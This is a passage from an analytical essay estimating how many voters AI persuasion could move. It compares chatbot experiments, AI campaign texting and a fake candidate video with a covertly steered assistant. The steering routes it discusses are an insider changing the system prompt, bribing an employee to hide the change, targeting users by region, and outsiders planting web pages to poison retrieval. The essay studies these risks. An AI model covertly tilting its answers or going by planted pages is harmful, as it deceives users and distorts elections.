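| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here only because Chen and colleagues assumed that they would keep their full effect outside a survey, while the video would keep just 1% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked about the video; the median was 14%. With the median, the video's effect would be 0.7 percentage points and a persuaded voter would cost about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, their cost per persuaded voter would rise to between about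 $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots would work.

Newer models have since outperformed short videos in experiments, but not by nearly enough to close a gap of that size.

### Getting people to talk

Few people accept an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot, even for money. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message, and 73, or 0.9%, sent two or more. Chen and colleagues suspect that a political campaign would do worse, because people tend to respond better to a university.

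At the same rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. The survey panel was cheaper per vote but had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried using AI to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that they gave a language model approved material and instructions, and had it ask voters about their concerns or try to change their minds. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he dislikes AI and wants to restrict new data centres.

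Tadepalli, citing CBS, writes that one campaign's chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

### The sceptics' argument about attention

Results like these support Simon's September 2026 argument that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

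Tadepalli argues that the midterms showed no sign of effective AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had been highly persuasive, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Linch (2026), writing for the research group Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a milder conclusion. Linch accepts that AI persuades better than professionals in experiments but gives more weight to its limited impact outside them, and guesses that its overall persuasive ability lies between that of an average person and an average professional.

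The response rates are better evidence than the election results. Many things can move an election by four points, and a video made with AI is not necessarily more persuasive than one made without it. A polling error of that size would also hide a small effect.

The argument about attention also applies less to steered assistants than to propaganda, because people who use an assistant have already come to it with a question. Tadepalli explicitly excludes cases in which an AI controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

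### An estimate for 20 million users

A simple formula combines reach and persuasion:

people moved = users in the target group × share who raise the topic × share of answers actually tilted × average shift among those who get tilted answers

Suppose the campaign fully controls an assistant with 20 million users in one country. The best available figure for its effect comes from the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in which eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point. That figure is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy, so it already includes the last three terms of the formula. The estimate is therefore 20 million × 1%, or 200,000 people. Multiplying again by the share of users who raise the topic would count that share twice. If that share were 12%, for example, the result would be 24,000,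 which is far too low.

The estimate of 200,000 people is very uncertain. Given the experiment's rough margin of error, calculated earlier, the true effect could be from zero to about 3.5 points, or up to 700,000 people. The experiment's chatbot opposed each participant's own view, so the estimate would fall to about 100,000 if half the users already agreed with the campaign.

Outside steering requires the separate terms because planted pages tilt only some of the answers. The experiment's open conversation moved opinion by 21 points. If concealment leaves 40% of that effect, as it did in the sponsored-books experiment, a covert conversation moves opinion by 8.4 points. About 12% of users (1 ÷ 8.4) must then have raised the topic for the average shift across all users to be 1 point. The 12% is only a working figure, because the same assumption gave 24% on the standardised scale.

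This share is roughly in line with the surveys. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew finding that about half of American adults use chatbots. If 8% of all adults used them for election information, that is about 16% of chatbot users, and fewer would have asked about any single policy. An error in the share would not change the estimate for full control, because a smaller share of users would need to have moved further to produce the same average.

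| | Full control | Planted pages, well-known topic | Planted pages, data void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million (assumed) | 20 million (assumed) | 20 million (assumed) |
| Share who raise the topic | 12% (inferred) | 12% (inferred) | 0.1% (assumed) |
| Share of answers tilted | 100% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) | 17% (from Demos) |
| Average shift | 8.4 pp (assumed) | 8.4 pp (assumed) | 8.4 pp (assumed) |
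| People moved | about 200,000 | about 2,000 | about 290 |

The 1% in the second column is probably high for a covert campaign, since the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations in the Latvian audit. The 17% comes from the Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice. A campaign can tilt each answer more easily in a data void, but it loses more than it gains if hardly anyone asks about the topic.

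### A fake video with 850,000 views

The fake video about James Talarico had more than 850,000 views on its first day. Nobody measured its effect on opinion, so the estimate has to borrow one. Chen and colleagues' tuition video had a lasting effect of 5 points in a survey, and their experts' guesses about how much would survive in real life give a range. Assume also that each view was by a different person in the target group:

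| Share of the survey effect that survives | Effect of one view | People moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the lowest guess | 0.05 pp | about 430 |
| 14%, the median guess | 0.7 pp | about 6,000 |
| 60%, the highest guess | 3 pp | about 25,500 |

The experts were judging advertisements about a policy. A fake video accusing a candidate of child abuse might do much more damage, or none if most viewers already opposed him or saw that it was fake.

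Full control of the assistant would move more people than the video in every row. At the median guess, it would take about 34 videos as popular as this one, each seen by different people, to move 200,000 people, and few exposed operations have had even one video that popular. Outside steering of a well-known topic would move about 2,000 people, which is more than the video would move only at the lowest guess.

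The ranking depends mainly on the share of answers the campaign tilts. At the median guess, steering overtakes the video once it tilts about 3% of answers on the topic. At the lowest guess, 0.2% is enough. The number of users and the share who raise the topic affect the result just as much, but they are broadly the same for an insider and an outsider trying to steer the same assistant. The share of tilted answers can range from close to zero for an outsider to close to 100% for an insider.

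### Small shifts and close elections

People who worry about steering reply to the sceptics that a small shift can decide a close election. Caucus AI calls the 15% of voters who planned to consult chatbots "small but potentially decisive". In a two-candidate contest, each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes, so if 200,000 of 20 million voters switched, the margin would change by 400,000 votes, or 2 percentage points.

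But opinions about a policy are easier to move than votes. The open chatbots in the American election study made people 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, a tenth of the 21-point effect on the economic policy. If covert steering also had a tenth as much effect on votes as on policy opinions, full control would move about 20,000 votes and change the margin by 0.2 points, and the outside campaign would move about 200 votes.

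An effect of 0.2 points would still be enough to change some results, but a campaign can rarely be sure in advance that a contest will be that close.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of gaining control of the assistant. An owner who already has control can tilt answers at almost no extra cost. For anyone else, gaining control is worth the money only if it costs less than persuading the same number of people with advertisements. At $7 to $100 per persuaded voter, a campaign could try to persuade 200,000 people with advertisements for between $1.4 million and $20 million, though at the higher price it would need 400 million views, or 20 for each of the assistant's users. That is too little to buy a leading AI company. It might be enough to bribe an employee, who would then have to hide the change from colleagues for weeks.

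An owner must also weigh the risk of exposure. Suppose influencing the 200,000 people is worth $20 million to the owner, who sees a 10% chance of being caught. Steering is then worthwhile only if exposure would cost the company less than $200 million in lost customers, fines and lawsuits. An owner who cares more about politics than profit may accept a larger loss, and a government that controls the company may not mind the loss at all.

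Propaganda is faster when a campaign needs people to hear about something new. The Talarico video reached its audience within a day, whereas a steered assistant reaches people only when they ask it questions. An insider can change a system prompt in minutes, so once a story is spreading, the assistant could mislead people who use it to check the story that same day. Planted pages can take hours or days to affect what the assistant retrieves.

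Insiders can also target people more precisely. An assistant's operator could tilt answers for users in only one region or language, much as advertisers choose their audience. Someone who plants a web page cannot choose who asks about it, and someone who posts a video cannot control where it spreads. Only Texans could vote for or against Talarico, so if one in ten of the video's viewers lived in Texas, the median estimate of 6,000 people would fall to about 600.
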